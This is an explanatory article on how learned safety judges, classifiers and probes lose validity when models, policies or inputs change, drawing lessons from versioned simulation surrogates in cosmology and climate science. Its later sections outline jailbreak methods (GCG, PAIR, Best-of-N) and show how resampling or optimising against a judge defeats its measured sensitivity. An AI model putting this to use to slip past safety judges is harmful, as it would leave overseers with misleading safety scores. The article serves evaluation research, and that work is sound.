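# Versioning and validity domains for learned proxy evaluators in AI safety evaluation

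## What is a learned proxy evaluator, and what can change around it?

A learned proxy evaluator is a trained model whose output people use in place of a slower or more expensive evaluation. In AI safety, the evaluation it replaces (the *reference*) is usually done by human raters who apply a written policy. For example, they might read a language model's response to a request for help with fraud and decide whether the response violates the policy. Engineers similarly train a *surrogate* to approximate a simulation that takes too long to run.

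A *judge* is a proxy that scores another model's responses. The *judged model* is the model that wrote those responses. The judge's *base model* is the model that a developer prompts or fine-tunes to build the judge.

The main argument for proxies is that they cost less than human graders. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Five labellers were paid to grade responses until the $2,500 budget ran out, which produced 1,361 graded responses at about $1.84 each. The paper's automated judge could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of the benchmark's prompts, or 3,756 responses, in about 15 minutes for less than $1. This made it several thousand times cheaper per response. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*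 (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used results from 82 models on the 5,694 prompts of a much larger benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024. Human grading of those roughly 467,000 responses at $1.84 each would cost about $860,000.

### The main kinds

The simplest judge to build is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) treats such a *prompted judge* as one prompt paired with one language model, plus a step that parses the model's reply into a decision. The instructions vary a good deal between judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six jailbreak evaluators on the same human-labelled responses. One of them, JailbreakBench, asks for a single overall verdict, while another, JADES, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and grades the response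 on each.

A *trained safety classifier* has the grading task trained into its weights. The HarmBench classifier, also one of Mu's six, is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B that takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and returns yes or no. Souly and colleagues also built a classifier by fine-tuning Gemma 2B on about 15,000 responses labelled by their own prompted judge, so it approximates a judge that is itself a proxy. Classifiers also differ in whether their policy is fixed in training or supplied at use. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta trained and tested its Llama Guard classifiers under one fixed list of harm categories. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the current rules each time it is used, so an operator can change the policy without changing the weights.

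A *reward model* learns from pairs of responses in which human annotators preferred one, and it gives higher scores to responses like the preferred ones. Developers mostly use reward models to train other models, but an evaluator can read the score as a measure of safety. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scorer, trained on data from annotators who weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together, and counted any risk score above 0.5 as a successful attack. An evaluator has to add such a cut-off because a preference only ranks two responses, and both may be harmful.

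A *probe* reads the judged model's activations, the internal numerical states that the model computes as it processes a prompt or response, instead of the text. A linear probe takes the activation vector at each token from one layer, multiplies it by a learned weight vector, averages the results over the tokens and raises a flag if the average exceeds a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, report error rates comparable to those of prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also found probes competitive with text-reading monitors, on full responses from a Qwen2.5 model. However, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes, a probe is specific to one checkpoint,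 a single saved version of the judged model's weights, whereas a judge that reads text can at least accept responses from any model.

A *benchmark predictor* replaces the full benchmark run. *Scales++* (2025) states the task formally: run a model on k items out of N, with k much smaller than N, and predict its average over all N. Spagliardi and colleagues do this with item response theory, a method from psychological testing. It gives each model a latent safety ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

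P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose an item has a = 2 and b = 1. A model with θ = 1 responds safely half the time, and a model with θ = 2 does so 88% of the time. Once a and b have been estimated for every item from other models' responses, a few well-chosen items are enough to estimate a new model's θ. On every benchmark where a correlation above 0.90 with the full-benchmark rankings was attainable, this method reached it with at least 80% fewer responses.

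A predictor that ranks models correctly can still misstate how often any of them fails. Most such methods also need earlier models' results on a common set of items, as *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) observes. If a judge labelled those results, the predictor inherits the judge's mistakes.

### One response through a judge pipeline

In StrongREJECT, the benchmark of Souly and colleagues, the pipeline starts with a forbidden request, which a jailbreak may rewrite. The judged model answers. Software then pastes the original request and the answer into a rubric, the written grading instructions, and sends the whole to the judge, which in the paper is GPT-4o-mini. The rubric asks whether the model refused (0 or 1), how convincing the answer was (1 to 5) and how specific it was (1 to 5). The judge writes a line of reasoning and a number for each question,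 a parser picks out the numbers, and a formula combines them:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Souly and colleagues convert both ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale before entering them in the formula, and skipping this step changes the score. In a constructed example, the judge marks an answer as a non-refusal and rates it 4 for convincing and 3 for specific. The ratings become (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 and (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the score is 0.625. With the raw ratings, the same formula gives 3.5. Dividing that by 5 gives 0.70, so changing units does not remove the difference. A refusal scores 0 either way, but a useless non-refusal with two ratings of 1 scores 0 with the rescaled ratings and 1 with the raw ones.

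Written descriptions sometimes omit the rescaling step. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a public reimplementation, gives the same formula and a range of 0 to 5 but doesn't mention rescaling. Nguyen and colleagues report that the thesis behind their experiments left the step out of its equation but used a success threshold of 0.5. The code may still have included the step. If it didn't, every non-refusal would have counted as a successful attack, because the lowest raw score for a non-refusal is 1.

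The individual scores can also be aggregated into a headline number in different ways. Souly and colleagues average over prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies the same rubric but counts any score above zero as a failure and uses 0.5 to mark higher severity. An answer with two ratings of 2 scores 0.25, so it counts as a failure but does not reach the higher-severity mark. The parser also affects the result. The Inspect Evals version skips judge outputs with missing fields, which makes the judged model look safer if the judge declines to grade the very worst responses. Mu ran the prompted judges on an "uncensored" base model to reduce such refusals.

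### Counting a judge's errors

The usual error measures all come from one small table. Mu ran the JailbreakBench judge prompt on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, of which human labels mark 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages (85.5% of verdicts correct, 64.7% of flags correct, and an F1 score, which combines correct flags with missed cases, of 69.6%) fit only one set of counts:

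| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: successful jailbreak | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Human label: failed jailbreak | 30 | 227 | 257 |
| Total | 85 | 245 | 330 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, here 55/73 (75%). *Specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes, here 227/257 (88%). The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that count as successful, which is 85/330 (26%) by the judge and 73/330 (22%) by the human labels. These two rates are close even though the judge got 48 responses wrong, because its 18 misses partly cancel its 30 false alarms.

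Raw agreement overstates how good a judge is when one label is common. A judge that passed all 330 responses without reading them would agree with the human labels 78% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, and would be zero for that judge. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In the table, the judge flags 25.8% of responses and the humans flag 22.1%, so by chance both would flag 5.7% and both would pass 57.8%, for a chance agreement of 63.5%. Observed agreement is 85.5%, so kappa is (0.855 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.60.

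Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts per goal, which should be reported with them. Nguyen and colleagues define the rate as the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt therefore scores 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. In their experiment, Llama 2 scored 0% on 50 unmodified harmful requests in the main benchmark. When they asked for 100 responses to each of the same requests, the rate rose to 50% under a Qwen3 judge using StrongREJECT's criteria.

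### Reliability and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction between reliability and validity from measurement theory in the social sciences. *Reliability* concerns random error, which shows up when scoring the same response again gives a different result. *Validity* concerns systematic error, and depends on whether the score tracks the quantity people take it to measure.

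An evaluator can be fully reliable and still have poor validity. String matching, an older method, counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. Because it is a plain text search, it always returns the same answer for the same response. Souly and colleagues found that it overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that its ranking of jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking. A team that runs its judge five times and gets stable verdicts has therefore tested the judge's reliability but not its validity.

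Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on judges has concentrated on reliability, and that where it has addressed validity, it has relied on correlation with human scores. That check is only as good as the human scores. They describe their literature review as selective, but human annotators do disagree in practice. On JailbreakQR, the other dataset in Mu's comparison, three annotators per response reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.823, where 1 is perfect. Mu therefore refers to a judge's "agreement" with the labels rather than its "correctness".

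Agreement between two judges is even weaker evidence, since they may share a bias. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* reports agreement and kappa between its own safety judge and the StrongREJECT rubric. Its human validation did not cover the rubric, so the paper does not combine the two into a ground truth.

### Four sources of change

A judge can also lose its validity from one month to the next. A safety score depends on the judged model, the judge, the inputs, and the policy or human standard behind the labels, and each can change without the others.

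Developers change the judged model whenever they release a new version or alter its sampling settings. If a provider hosts the judge, it can change without its users' knowledge, a risk that Souly and colleagues mention. Deliberately switching judges can also change the results drastically. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, keyword matching counted attacks through low-resource languages as successful in 144 of 150 cases, the preference-trained scorer in 94 and the Qwen3 judge in 4. Some of that gap may come from how each procedure chose among several responses to the same request. The inputs can change too, as in the Inspect Evals version of StrongREJECT, which has 324 prompts where the paper has 313.

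Policies also change. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI had recently lifted a ban on military uses of its models. Because policies change, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the policy from the judge. They define the true criterion as what an expert would rule under the stated policy, which the judge imperfectly approximates. They also show that test prompts can fail to match the policy. Of ten "political activities" prompts in a published jailbreak study, they found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

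A hypothetical example shows why these changes can't be told apart from the reported rate of harmful responses alone. A team sends 1,000 prompts to a model each month and collects one response to each. In the first month, 100 responses are harmful under the policy, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The judge flags 90 of the harmful responses and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so the team reports a rate of 18%. In the second month, the team reports 26%.

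| What changed | Harmful under the policy in force | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 18% |
| Judged model: a new version complies more often | 200 | 180 | 80 | 26% |
| Judge: specificity falls to 81% | 100 | 90 | 170 | 26% |
| Inputs: new prompts are harder to refuse safely | 200 | 180 | 80 | 26% |
| Policy: 100 responses that were allowed now count as harmful, and the judge follows the new rules equally well | 200 | 180 | 80 | 26% |

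The developer shipped a less safe model in only one of the four cases. Even a perfect count of the judge's errors would not show which case had occurred, because three of the rows have identical counts. The team would have to know what it had held fixed. If it kept the first month's responses, it could score them again under the old instructions, and any figure other than 18% would indicate a change in the judge or random variation in its verdicts.

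For some proxies, two of the sources of change are linked. A new checkpoint of the judged model changes what a probe reads, and changing a policy written in a judge's prompt also changes the judge. By contrast, a classifier that learned its policy in training stays the same when the policy changes. Suppose the policy in the constructed case widens and nobody updates the judge, so it still flags the newly forbidden responses at its old false-alarm rate of 10%. It now catches 90 of the original 100 harmful responses and 10 of the new 100. Its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 50%, but the reported score is still 18% because the judge flags the same responses as before.

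## How do builders of simulation surrogates handle validity ranges and code versions?

If developers revise a simulation code, its surrogate keeps returning the old code's answers, just as a judge that nobody updates after a policy change keeps applying the old policy. The more careful builders therefore record which version of the code they ran, with what settings and over what inputs.

### Building a surrogate

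Cosmologists use programs called Einstein-Boltzmann codes to predict what telescopes should see in a universe with given properties. The inputs are a few numbers, such as the density of ordinary matter and the Hubble constant H0, which measures how fast the universe is expanding today. The outputs include power spectra, curves that show how strongly matter or radiation varies at each scale. CAMB, one of the main codes, takes about 20 seconds per calculation at the accuracy that new experiments need, and fitting a model to data requires many calculations. *A complete framework for cosmological emulation and inference with CosmoPower* (Jense, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) presents surrogates of CAMB that take about 0.1 seconds per calculation. They cut the time for one analysis from about 10 hours to 20 minutes.

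The builders first chose a range for each input and drew 100,000 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are combinations and uses each slice once, so it leaves no large gap in any single range. They ran CAMB on the combinations and discarded the far less than 1% that were physically impossible. They then trained neural networks to predict CAMB's outputs from its inputs and compared the predictions with CAMB's actual outputs.

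A fair comparison uses runs that were left out of the network's training. Jense and colleagues say they kept 20% of the runs for validation, but the configuration file they print has 10%. Their accuracy plots also seem to include training runs, which would make the networks look more accurate than they are. The effect is probably small with 100,000 runs and smooth outputs, but it could be large with a few hundred runs.

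### What the record contains

Each CosmoPower surrogate comes with a "packaging prescription", a text file that both people and software can read. For the standard cosmological model, it contains:

- the name and version of the emulated code (CAMB 1.5.0)
- CAMB's accuracy settings and choices of physical model
- the number of training runs and the range of every sampled input, such as H0 from 40 to 100 km/s/Mpc
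- each network's inputs, outputs, architecture and training settings.

The settings are necessary because a version number doesn't fully identify the reference. Jense and colleagues replaced CAMB's default calculation of how the first atoms formed with a newer one called CosmoRec. Someone who installed CAMB 1.5.0 and kept the defaults would compare the surrogate with a slightly different reference.

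Software can also use the record automatically. If a user turns on CosmoPower's "fall-through" option, CosmoPower checks that the recorded code and version are installed. If an input then falls outside the trained range, it issues a warning and runs the original code instead. Jense and colleagues recommend this only in limited circumstances, because frequent fall-through can take more computation than training a new surrogate on a wider range.

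Engineering standards call for similar records. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, covers models that inform decisions that may affect human safety or a mission's success. Its requirements are meant to ensure that decision makers can easily find a summary of a model's "limits of operation" and see when someone has violated them. In the current revision, NASA (2024) turned several recommendations into requirements, including those to record the data and software used to develop a model and to give guidance on its use. The revision also requires projects to track defects. NASA (2026) has since added an appendix on "use statements" to the accompanying handbook. However, the standard excludes models embedded in control software, which fall under separate requirements, according to a passage quoted in NASA's software engineering handbook.

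### Accuracy inside the range

The input ranges show where the builders sampled, but the surrogate's error can vary a lot within them. Jense and colleagues express errors as a fraction of cosmic variance, the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect telescope because there is only one sky to observe. Almost all their surrogates for the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light in the universe, have errors well below 10% of cosmic variance. The exception is the surrogate for a model in which dark energy changes over time, described by two extra inputs, w0 and wa. Some of its errors reach about 80% of cosmic variance at small scales. Jense and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's complexity, the wide ranges they chose for w0 and wa, and different combinations of inputs producing nearly the same spectrum. They released the surrogate anyway, partly because the CMB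 reveals little about how dark energy works.

A user who read only the ranges would have no reason to trust this surrogate less than the others. A useful validity statement therefore needs an error for each region and each output, as well as the ranges.

A validity range also needs to be stated for a particular use. *CosmoPower* (Spurio Mancini, Piras and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the original software, has a table captioned "Ranges of validity of our emulators". The Hubble parameter h (H0 divided by 100) runs from 0.64 to 0.82 in the surrogates for galaxy surveys and from 0.2 to 1.0 in those for the CMB. Each range matches the one assumed in an earlier analysis of that kind. Spurio Mancini and colleagues also argue that only a full analysis can completely test a surrogate, and that different analyses need different accuracy. One reason is that small errors in the same direction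 at many scales can add up to a large error in the final answer. Jense and colleagues ran such a test by simulating data from known inputs and trying to recover those inputs. The surrogate's answers were within a tenth of a standard deviation of the true values, both for the standard model and for a model with varying neutrino mass.

Accuracy varies even more between the outputs of a climate surrogate. In *Autocalibration of the E3SM Version 2 Atmosphere Model Using a PCA-Based Surrogate*, Yarger, Wagman and colleagues (2023) ran 250 ten-year simulations of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, and fitted polynomials to the results so that they could tune five of the model's inputs to match observations. The surrogate explains 48% of the variance in the simulated fields overall, but its R-squared for the planet's energy balance, a single global number, is 0.996. It could therefore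 be excellent for a question about global energy and poor for one about local rainfall. Some of the unexplained variance may also be random weather, which no function of the five inputs could predict.

### Detecting extrapolation

A *range check* compares each input with its recorded minimum and maximum. It takes little compute and catches obvious misuse, but it can miss unusual combinations of inputs because it tests each one separately. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, built surrogates for chemical reactions in interstellar gas. Their largest problem has 39 varying inputs and a dataset of 8,192 starting conditions. The box formed by 39 input ranges has about 550 billion corners, so almost every corner is far from any run in the dataset, yet all of them pass a range check. The check also ignores anything that was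 held constant. CosmoPower's standard surrogate assumes a total neutrino mass of 0.06 eV, and because this mass isn't an input, a range check can't detect that a user needs a different value.

Checking a new point's *distance to the training data* would catch points in the empty corners. The user rescales the inputs, measures how far the point lies from the nearest training runs, and rejects it if the distance is too large. But a distance that is harmless along one input may be too large along another, so the surrogate's builder has to know which inputs need tighter limits. Jense and colleagues found that adding the effective number of neutrino-like particles as an input required more training runs than adding the neutrino mass, because the number of particles changes the CMB spectrum more strongly at all scales.

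Some surrogates give a *predictive variance* with each output. A Gaussian process, for example, is based on the assumption that nearby inputs give similar outputs, and its variance grows as a point moves away from the training runs. That variance is only as reliable as the assumption about how quickly outputs can change. Once the settings that encode this assumption are fixed, the variance depends on the training runs' inputs but not their outputs, so an unexpected jump in the outputs doesn't change it.

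*Ensemble disagreement* makes no explicit assumption of this kind. Janssen and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random starting points and used the spread of their predictions to flag those that might be wrong. They defined the worst 1% of errors as catastrophic. For two simpler types of network, flagging fewer than 20% of predictions caught more than 80% of the catastrophic errors on every dataset.

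Catching them this way still takes a lot of computing time. In a hypothetical example, the original solver takes 100 units of time per prediction and the whole ensemble takes 1. If every query goes to the ensemble and 20% also go to the solver, the average time per query is 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 units. This reduces the speedup over the solver alone from a hundredfold to less than fivefold.

Ensembles can also agree on a wrong answer. Janssen and colleagues tested a third type of network, which compresses the chemistry into a few hidden variables and computes how they change over time. On one dataset, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 80, while the five copies typically differed from one another by only about 2%. The copies shared a design that didn't suit the problem, so they failed in the same way. All these tests used new points from the same distribution as the training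 data. Janssen and colleagues expect disagreement to grow outside that distribution, but say this needs further study.

A validity statement for a single prediction doesn't cover a chain of predictions, because repeated use can take a surrogate out of its domain even when the first input was well inside it. In a full simulation of a gas cloud, the chemistry at one step becomes the input to the next. When Janssen and colleagues fed predictions back in this way, the average error of one network rose from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of almost 9. They suspect that small errors push later inputs into regions outside the network's training data.

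Builders can also test for weaknesses before anyone uses the surrogate. Janssen and colleagues' benchmark, CODES, includes an extrapolation test, which trains a model on shortened time series and scores it on the later times left out. Its sparsity test retrains the model on fewer samples. Repeating either test at several levels of severity shows whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses. The 2026 paper defines these tests but mostly reports results on uncertainty, so it doesn't show how its surrogates would do on them.

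All four run-time checks can miss the same error. Suppose a function is flat except for one narrow dip, and no training run landed in the dip. A query there can be within range and close to several training runs, with low predictive variance and full agreement across the ensemble, yet the prediction is wrong. Only another run of the original code inside the dip would reveal the error.

### Testing and retraining

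In *Efficient Learning of Accurate Surrogates for Simulations of Complex Systems*, Diaw, McKerns and colleagues (2022) search for such places. Their software saves every run of the simulation code in a database. When new runs arrive, it tests the current surrogate against the stored data. The surrogate passes if its average and largest discrepancies are both below set limits (0.00001 and 0.0001 in one experiment). If the surrogate fails, the software retrains it on everything in the database. If retraining isn't enough, the software requests more runs and tries again.

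A surrogate may pass once only because the data so far were easy, so Diaw and colleagues have a stricter version in which each pass triggers a new round of sampling. Sampling ends when the discrepancies have stayed small over several rounds, or when three rounds have found no new peaks or valleys in the code's output.

They compared two ways of choosing new runs: spreading them across the input space partly at random, or using an optimiser to search for peaks and valleys. Spreading them out reached the required average accuracy sooner, but on a standard test function whose minimum lies in a long, narrow valley, the optimiser's runs gave a much more accurate surrogate near the minimum. The average error barely reflected this difference because the valley is a small part of the input space. Accuracy near extremes can matter a great deal in physics, since they often mark the start of a new phenomenon.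 Their main application was matter as dense as that inside neutron stars, where pressure stops rising during a change of phase. Producing a valid surrogate there took 6,846 runs.

Diaw and colleagues judge a surrogate's validity by the distance from each stored run to the nearest point on the surrogate's curve, usually counting differences in input as well as output. In a constructed example, the true output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.000 and the surrogate's jumps at x = 1.001. Between the two jumps, the surrogate is wrong by 1, but the distance to its curve is at most 0.001. That surrogate may be good enough for locating the jump roughly, but it would badly mislead someone who needs the value at x = 1.0005.

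If the database stores only inputs and outputs, a change to the code will leave it with a mixture of old and new outputs, and retraining will fit a compromise between the two. To extend the method to systems that change over time, Diaw and colleagues suggest using timestamps or marking old training data as invalid. Recording the code version with each run would serve the same purpose when the code changes.

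### When the code changes

Suppose a team has validated a surrogate against one version of a code and the developers release another. At any given input, the triangle inequality limits how wrong the surrogate can now be:

|surrogate − new code| ≤ |surrogate − old code| + |old code − new code|

The old validation measured the surrogate's error against the old code, so even a thorough validation contains no information about how the two versions differ.

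In a constructed example, the old code returns 100.0 and the surrogate returns 100.4, an error of 0.4. The new version's output differs from the old one's by 1.0. If the new version returns 99.0, the surrogate's error rises to 1.4, the largest that the inequality allows. If it returns 101.0, the error is only 0.6. With a tolerance of 1.0, the surrogate fails in the first case and passes in the second, but its validation report would be the same in both.

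The inequality also holds for the largest error over a set of inputs and for the root-mean-square error, but it can fail for percentiles. Suppose 99% of old errors are below 0.4, and the versions differ by less than 1.0 at 99% of inputs. The combined error is then guaranteed to be below 1.4 at only 98% of inputs, because the two sets of exceptions may not overlap.

When a simulation code is updated, a team that kept its old validation runs can run the new code on some of the same held-out inputs. Comparing the new outputs with the surrogate's predictions gives the surrogate's current error, and comparing them with the old code's stored outputs shows how much the code has changed. If the error is too large, the team can retrain the surrogate, or adapt the old one with fewer new runs. The inputs should cover the surrogate's whole range, because an update may change results in only part of it.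 For instance, a correction to how the cosmology code CAMB handles changing dark energy might make no difference in the standard model, where dark energy is constant.

Yarger and colleagues give the commit hash of the code behind their E3SM surrogate's 250 training runs. A commit hash is computed from the code's contents and history, so it is more precise than a version number and lets anyone retrieve exactly the same files. The code was older than the official release of E3SM version 2, but they call it "E3SMv2" because it "has the same climate". This amounts to claiming that the difference between the versions is negligible, and the appendix where they make this claim doesn't describe a test of it.

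E3SM's developers may well have compared the two versions. A convincing comparison would need several runs of each version, with identical settings but different starting conditions, because even in the same code, tiny changes in the starting conditions give different weather and slightly different ten-year averages. For every output that the surrogate predicts, the difference between versions could then be compared with the spread among runs of the same version.

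The comparison would need runs across the whole input range the surrogate is meant for, not only at the default settings. When Yarger and colleagues used the surrogate to find the best settings, two of the five were exactly at the edge of their ranges. The comparison would also need enough runs to detect a difference that matters. The tuned settings reduced the model's average error against observations by 2.7%, so a test that could miss a 3% change would not be sensitive enough. If the tuned run and the hand-tuned run it was compared with used different versions of the code, some of that 2.7% could come from the code.

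### What carries over to judges

Most of a surrogate's record has a counterpart for a judge:

| Surrogate | Judge |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the code | Written policy and its revision |
| Accuracy settings and physical model | Raters' instructions, number of raters per response, rule for settling disagreements |
| Number and source of training runs | Number and source of labelled responses |
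| Network and training settings | Base model, prompt or weights, parser, threshold |
| Range of every input | No direct counterpart |

The two-part error limit also applies to judges. For yes-or-no labels, a judge's disagreement rate with a new policy is at most its disagreement rate with the old policy plus the share of responses whose correct label has changed. In a hypothetical example, a judge disagrees with the old labels on 8% of responses, and a policy revision changes 5% of the labels. The judge then disagrees with the new labels on between 3% and 13% of responses. The team can measure the 5% without running the judge, by having people relabel the same responses under the new policy.

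Human labels are noisier than the output of most simulation codes, though. Running CAMB twice with identical settings should give the same spectrum, but two careful raters can disagree about the same response. If relabelling changes 9% of the labels, some of those changes would have happened under the old policy too. To estimate how many, the team needs a second group of raters to relabel the responses under the old policy, for the same reason that a climate comparison needs several runs of each version.

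Human labels are also expensive. CosmoPower's 100,000 training runs, at 20 seconds each, would take about 23 days on one machine, or less if run in parallel. StrongREJECT's human grading cost $1.84 per response, and at that rate 100,000 labels would cost $184,000 with one rater each. A policy change therefore makes it tempting to keep the old labels and hope that few are wrong.

The missing input range is a more basic problem. It is easy to check whether H0 is between 40 and 100, but a written response has no such coordinates. An evaluator can record its length and language, yet two responses that match on both can differ in whether they contain working instructions for a crime. Without a range, there is no simple rule for when to use human raters instead. Distance can be measured between numerical representations of texts, but as with simulation inputs, two that are close together may have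 very different right answers. Several judges built on one base model may also miss the same problems it does, much as Janssen and colleagues' five networks shared a flawed design.

The biggest difference between a judge and a cosmological emulator is that someone may have chosen the judge's inputs because of how it scores them, whereas the value of H0 doesn't depend on the emulator's output. A model trained with a judge's score as its reward will tend towards responses that the judge scores well, including those it scores too highly.

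Surrogate builders encounter a mild form of this when they optimise. Yarger and colleagues tried four types of surrogate with similar accuracy on held-out runs (R-squared between 0.44 and 0.48). The surrogates' recommended values for one setting, the fall speed of cloud ice, ranged from about 1,007 to 1,400. Similar average accuracy therefore didn't guarantee similar behaviour at the settings the optimiser chose. For this reason, Yarger and colleagues ran the real climate model at their preferred surrogate's recommended settings. This confirmed the average improvement but also showed that errors in precipitation had grown by 6.3%.

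Optimising against a judge can make its original validation almost useless. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses on a random sample, and an attacker generates 20 harmful variants of each response and submits one that the judge passes, if there is one. If the judge's misses are independent, which is unlikely in practice, at least one variant passes 1 − 0.9^20 = 88% of the time, so the judge's sensitivity on the submitted responses is 12%. In this constructed example, the judge, the policy and the topics of the responses are all the same as when the team measured 90%.

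## Where do safety judges stop agreeing with people, and how should their domain be stated?

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark agreed with human raters on 83% of 100 responses from a dataset for comparing judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) found that the same classifier agreed with human raters only 45% of the time in part of its test, on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmful requests. Half of the responses in each test were harmful, so guessing would have scored 50%. An accuracy figure for this classifier is hard to interpret without a description of the responses it was measured on.

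### Judging the results of attacks

HarmBench's test set contains 400 harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 of them at random and put them to four open-weight models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, in five ways:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
- GCG adds a suffix that an optimiser has tuned to make the model start complying.
- GCG-REINFORCE also tunes a suffix, but uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
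- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N (BoN) makes random changes to the request's characters, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful.

Most attempts fail, so to avoid spending the labelling budget on refusals, Schwinn and colleagues first ran a StrongREJECT classifier and kept only the responses it scored above 0.5. People then graded these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers graded 2,370 responses themselves and paid for another 4,272 gradings through Labelbox. The total is 6,642, as in the abstract; the 6,442 in the introduction is a slip. The raters judged only 1,437 (22%) of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged to be harmful, and 5,205 (78%) to be harmless. The paper reports these two percentages the wrong way round.

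Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the responses, with harmful responses making up half of the set for each pairing of attack and model. Many accuracies were close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to direct requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B but 58% for Gemma 3 27B. How hard it is to judge an attack's results therefore depends on the model under attack as well as the attack. Accuracy also varied between harm categories and between individual requests.

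A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain these results. The *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

The paper's title is still too strong as a general claim about judges. The paper's dataset leaves out every response that StrongREJECT did not flag as harmful, including the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output and are easy to judge. For example, a hypothetical judge that gets all 900 plain refusals and 55 of 100 difficult responses right has an overall accuracy of 95.5%, but it is barely better than chance on the difficult responses, which determine the attack's success rate. The dataset also can't show how often the four judges miss the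 kinds of harmful response that StrongREJECT misses.

Some of the disagreement may come from different policies. Schwinn and colleagues' raters counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work, as long as the response was an attempt to comply. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own list of harm categories, so the judge could apply that list correctly and still disagree with these raters. Careless labelling is a less likely explanation, because the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid gradings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

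The judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues tested each judge on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's from 59% to 30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

*JudgeStressTest* collects 971 responses that at most one of the four judges got right. It is useful for studying the errors these judges share, but the selection lowers their scores. The four judges can average at most 25%, while a coin flip would average 50%. A new judge that scores higher than all four may therefore be no more accurate overall and may only make different errors.

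### How repeated attempts inflate success

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and an attacker gets 100 responses to each request. If the model never complies and the judge's errors are independent, the judge flags at least one of the 100 with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An evaluator who counts any flag as a success would report that the attack works on about 63% of requests.

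Real errors aren't independent, which usually makes the inflation smaller. In the extreme case, if the judge wrongly flagged every response to 1% of the requests and none to the rest, the reported success rate would stay at 1% however many attempts the attacker made. The average false-positive rate would be the same as with independent errors, so evaluators need to measure how the errors cluster by request.

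This complicates the earlier result from Nguyen and colleagues, in which Llama 2's measured failure rate rose from 0% to 50% when they asked for 100 responses per request. A false-positive rate of 0.7% with independent errors would produce that 50% even if the model never complied. The rise may well be real, but the judge's verdicts can't show this unless its false-positive rate is known to be much lower.

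BoN's 10,000 attempts make the requirement almost impossible to meet. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% per request, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 195,000, again assuming independence. If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that a judge is good enough would take about 585,000 harmless responses without one false alarm. Having people read the flagged responses is much less work.

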